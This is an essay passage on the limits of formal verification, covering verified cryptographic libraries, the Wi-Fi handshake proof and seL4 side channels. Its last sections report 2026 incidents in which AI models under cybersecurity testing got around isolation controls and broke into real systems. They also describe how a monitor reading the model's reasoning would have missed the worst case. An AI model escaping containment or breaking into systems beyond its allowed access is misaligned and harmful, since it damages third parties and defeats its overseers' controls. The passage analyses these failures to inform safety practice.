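Developers have since moved verified code from research prototypes into widely used products. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in code that had no proof. One of those, a mismatch between versions of the code in the order of a number's bytes, caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging service Signal.

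Every verified system has what Kobeissi calls a verification boundary, between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. He argues that developers create false confidence when they don't make clear where this boundary lies. Someone who chooses a "verified" library may reasonably think that all of it is verified.

The developer, Cryspen (CE Labs in Kobeissi's paper), disagreed strongly, writing that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, quoted and disputed this claim the same day in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). Both sides have a reputation at stake, and part of the disagreement may be about words. If a specification is wrong, one person will call that a bug in verified code while another calls it a bug in the specification, but either way it can stop a user's messages from decrypting.

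Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) also gives the history of an older library, HACL*. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified source code, from which their tools generate 135,000 lines of lower-level code. The project has had "several bugs" in nine years of use. That seems very few for so much code, though it is the developer's own account.

### Two theorems that stayed true

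When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges a few messages, called a handshake, with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford University published a proof that, under standard assumptions about the cryptography, the handshake gives the phone and the access point a key that nobody else knows and lets each be sure of the other's identity.

In 2017 two researchers in Belgium, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, showed that an attacker within range could get around the encryption anyway. Almost every device with Wi-Fi needed an update. But the attacker never learned the key or impersonated either party, so the 2005 theorem was still true.

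The missing premise was that a device puts each key into use only once. The encryption that follows the handshake is safe only if this holds. The proof covered how devices agree on the key but did not model what a device does with it afterwards. Engineers had good reasons to trust the handshake and the encryption separately, but nobody had proved that the two were safe together. Similarly, the warehouse engineer could prove that the vehicle's computer always sends the brake command, and the manufacturer could prove that the brakes always respond to it, but the command could still arrive in a form the brakes don't recognise.

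In 2020 other researchers published a proof that does cover how devices use the keys. They showed that the corrected protocol is secure in their larger model, which has its own assumptions.

The case of seL4 is different, because its developers knew about the missing premise. The kernel's confidentiality proof shows that a program can't learn another program's secrets through the kernel unless the system's configuration allows it. The formal model behind that proof includes memory but not how long operations take. On a real processor, that time can depend on what other programs have been doing, and so can reveal something about them. Engineers call an unintended route like this a *side channel*.

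In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of side channels that together affected most modern processors. Correct code alone could not guarantee that an operating system was immune. The proof that the seL4 kernel isolates programs from one another rules out all leaks only if its model includes every route by which information can pass between them. The seL4 developers acknowledge in their published list of assumptions that it does not, so the proof covers only the routes in the model. The other main theorem, that the kernel does what its specification requires, does not depend on this premise.

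Several researchers, including some from the seL4 team, had already measured leaks of this kind on the verified kernel in 2014. They found that defences highly effective on older processors were weaker on newer ones. An assumption can therefore become less accurate while the software and its proof stay the same.

The designers at Thule never thought of the moon, whereas the seL4 team wrote down its assumption that the processor would not leak information through side channels, and went on to study such leaks. A customer who reads the list of assumptions therefore knows that she needs separate protection against them. But the processor still leaked, and the list doesn't help a customer who has only heard that seL4 is "proved secure".

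### Why there is no failure rate

These cases don't show how often verified systems fail. The Wi-Fi handshake is famous because it broke, and few people would write a paper about a verified protocol that had worked without trouble for twelve years. Dividing the number of famous failures by the number of verified systems would therefore not give a meaningful failure rate, even if we knew the second number. The 16 bugs don't give a rate either, because they come from three prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues advise care in generalising from so few.

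The evidence about where verified systems fail is better, because both teams that searched for bugs also examined the proved parts closely. Some of those parts may still contain bugs that nobody has found. All the evidence also comes from programs with exact specifications. A compiler's developers can at least write down what a correct translation is, but for an AI system that gives advice or acts on the internet, much more of what matters would fall outside the proof. A low bug count in CompCert's verified stages is therefore a poor guide to how safe such a system would be.

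### Isolation that nobody had proved

AI companies test whether their models can break into computers, and they try to run these tests in environments with no outside connection. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had reached real systems during such tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

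Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The test instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner.

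In these incidents, people relied on the false assumption that the test environments were isolated. Nobody had proved this at either company, so the incidents are not examples of a failed theorem or of a true theorem with a false premise. They are relevant because any guarantee about such a test would need the same assumption, and the companies had seemed well placed to make sure it was true.

The assumption failed in different ways. In Anthropic's tests, the connection was open before the models did anything, and the company accepts that checking all the routes to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem. OpenAI's models made the assumption false through their own actions. An engineer can measure how slippery a wet floor is once and expect the result to hold for a while, but a measurement of a test environment is much less reliable if the system inside it is looking for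 a way out. A proof of isolation would have to cover everything the system might try, including methods its designers had never heard of.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. A model broke into a real system in about one run in 23,500. This figure does not measure how often isolation failed, because it excludes runs in which a model could reach the internet but did not break into a real system.

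The count was also too low. Anthropic later explained that its automated search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. One of them, from January 2026, contained a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. The company then scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. So the isolation had been failing since at least January, but Anthropic began looking for such failures only in late July, after OpenAI's announcement. The two affected organisations it had reached by the time of its first report hadn't noticed anything either.

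In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. Isolation would have prevented the harm, but it would also have left this fault undiscovered for longer.

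The company later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the behaviour. Those that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. But a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Any runtime monitor has this weakness if it shares a fault with the system it watches. A simple program that repeatedly tried to contact an outside address from inside the test environment would have checked the isolation directly, whatever the model wrote. It would probably have found the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but it might have missed a route that OpenAI's models had created.
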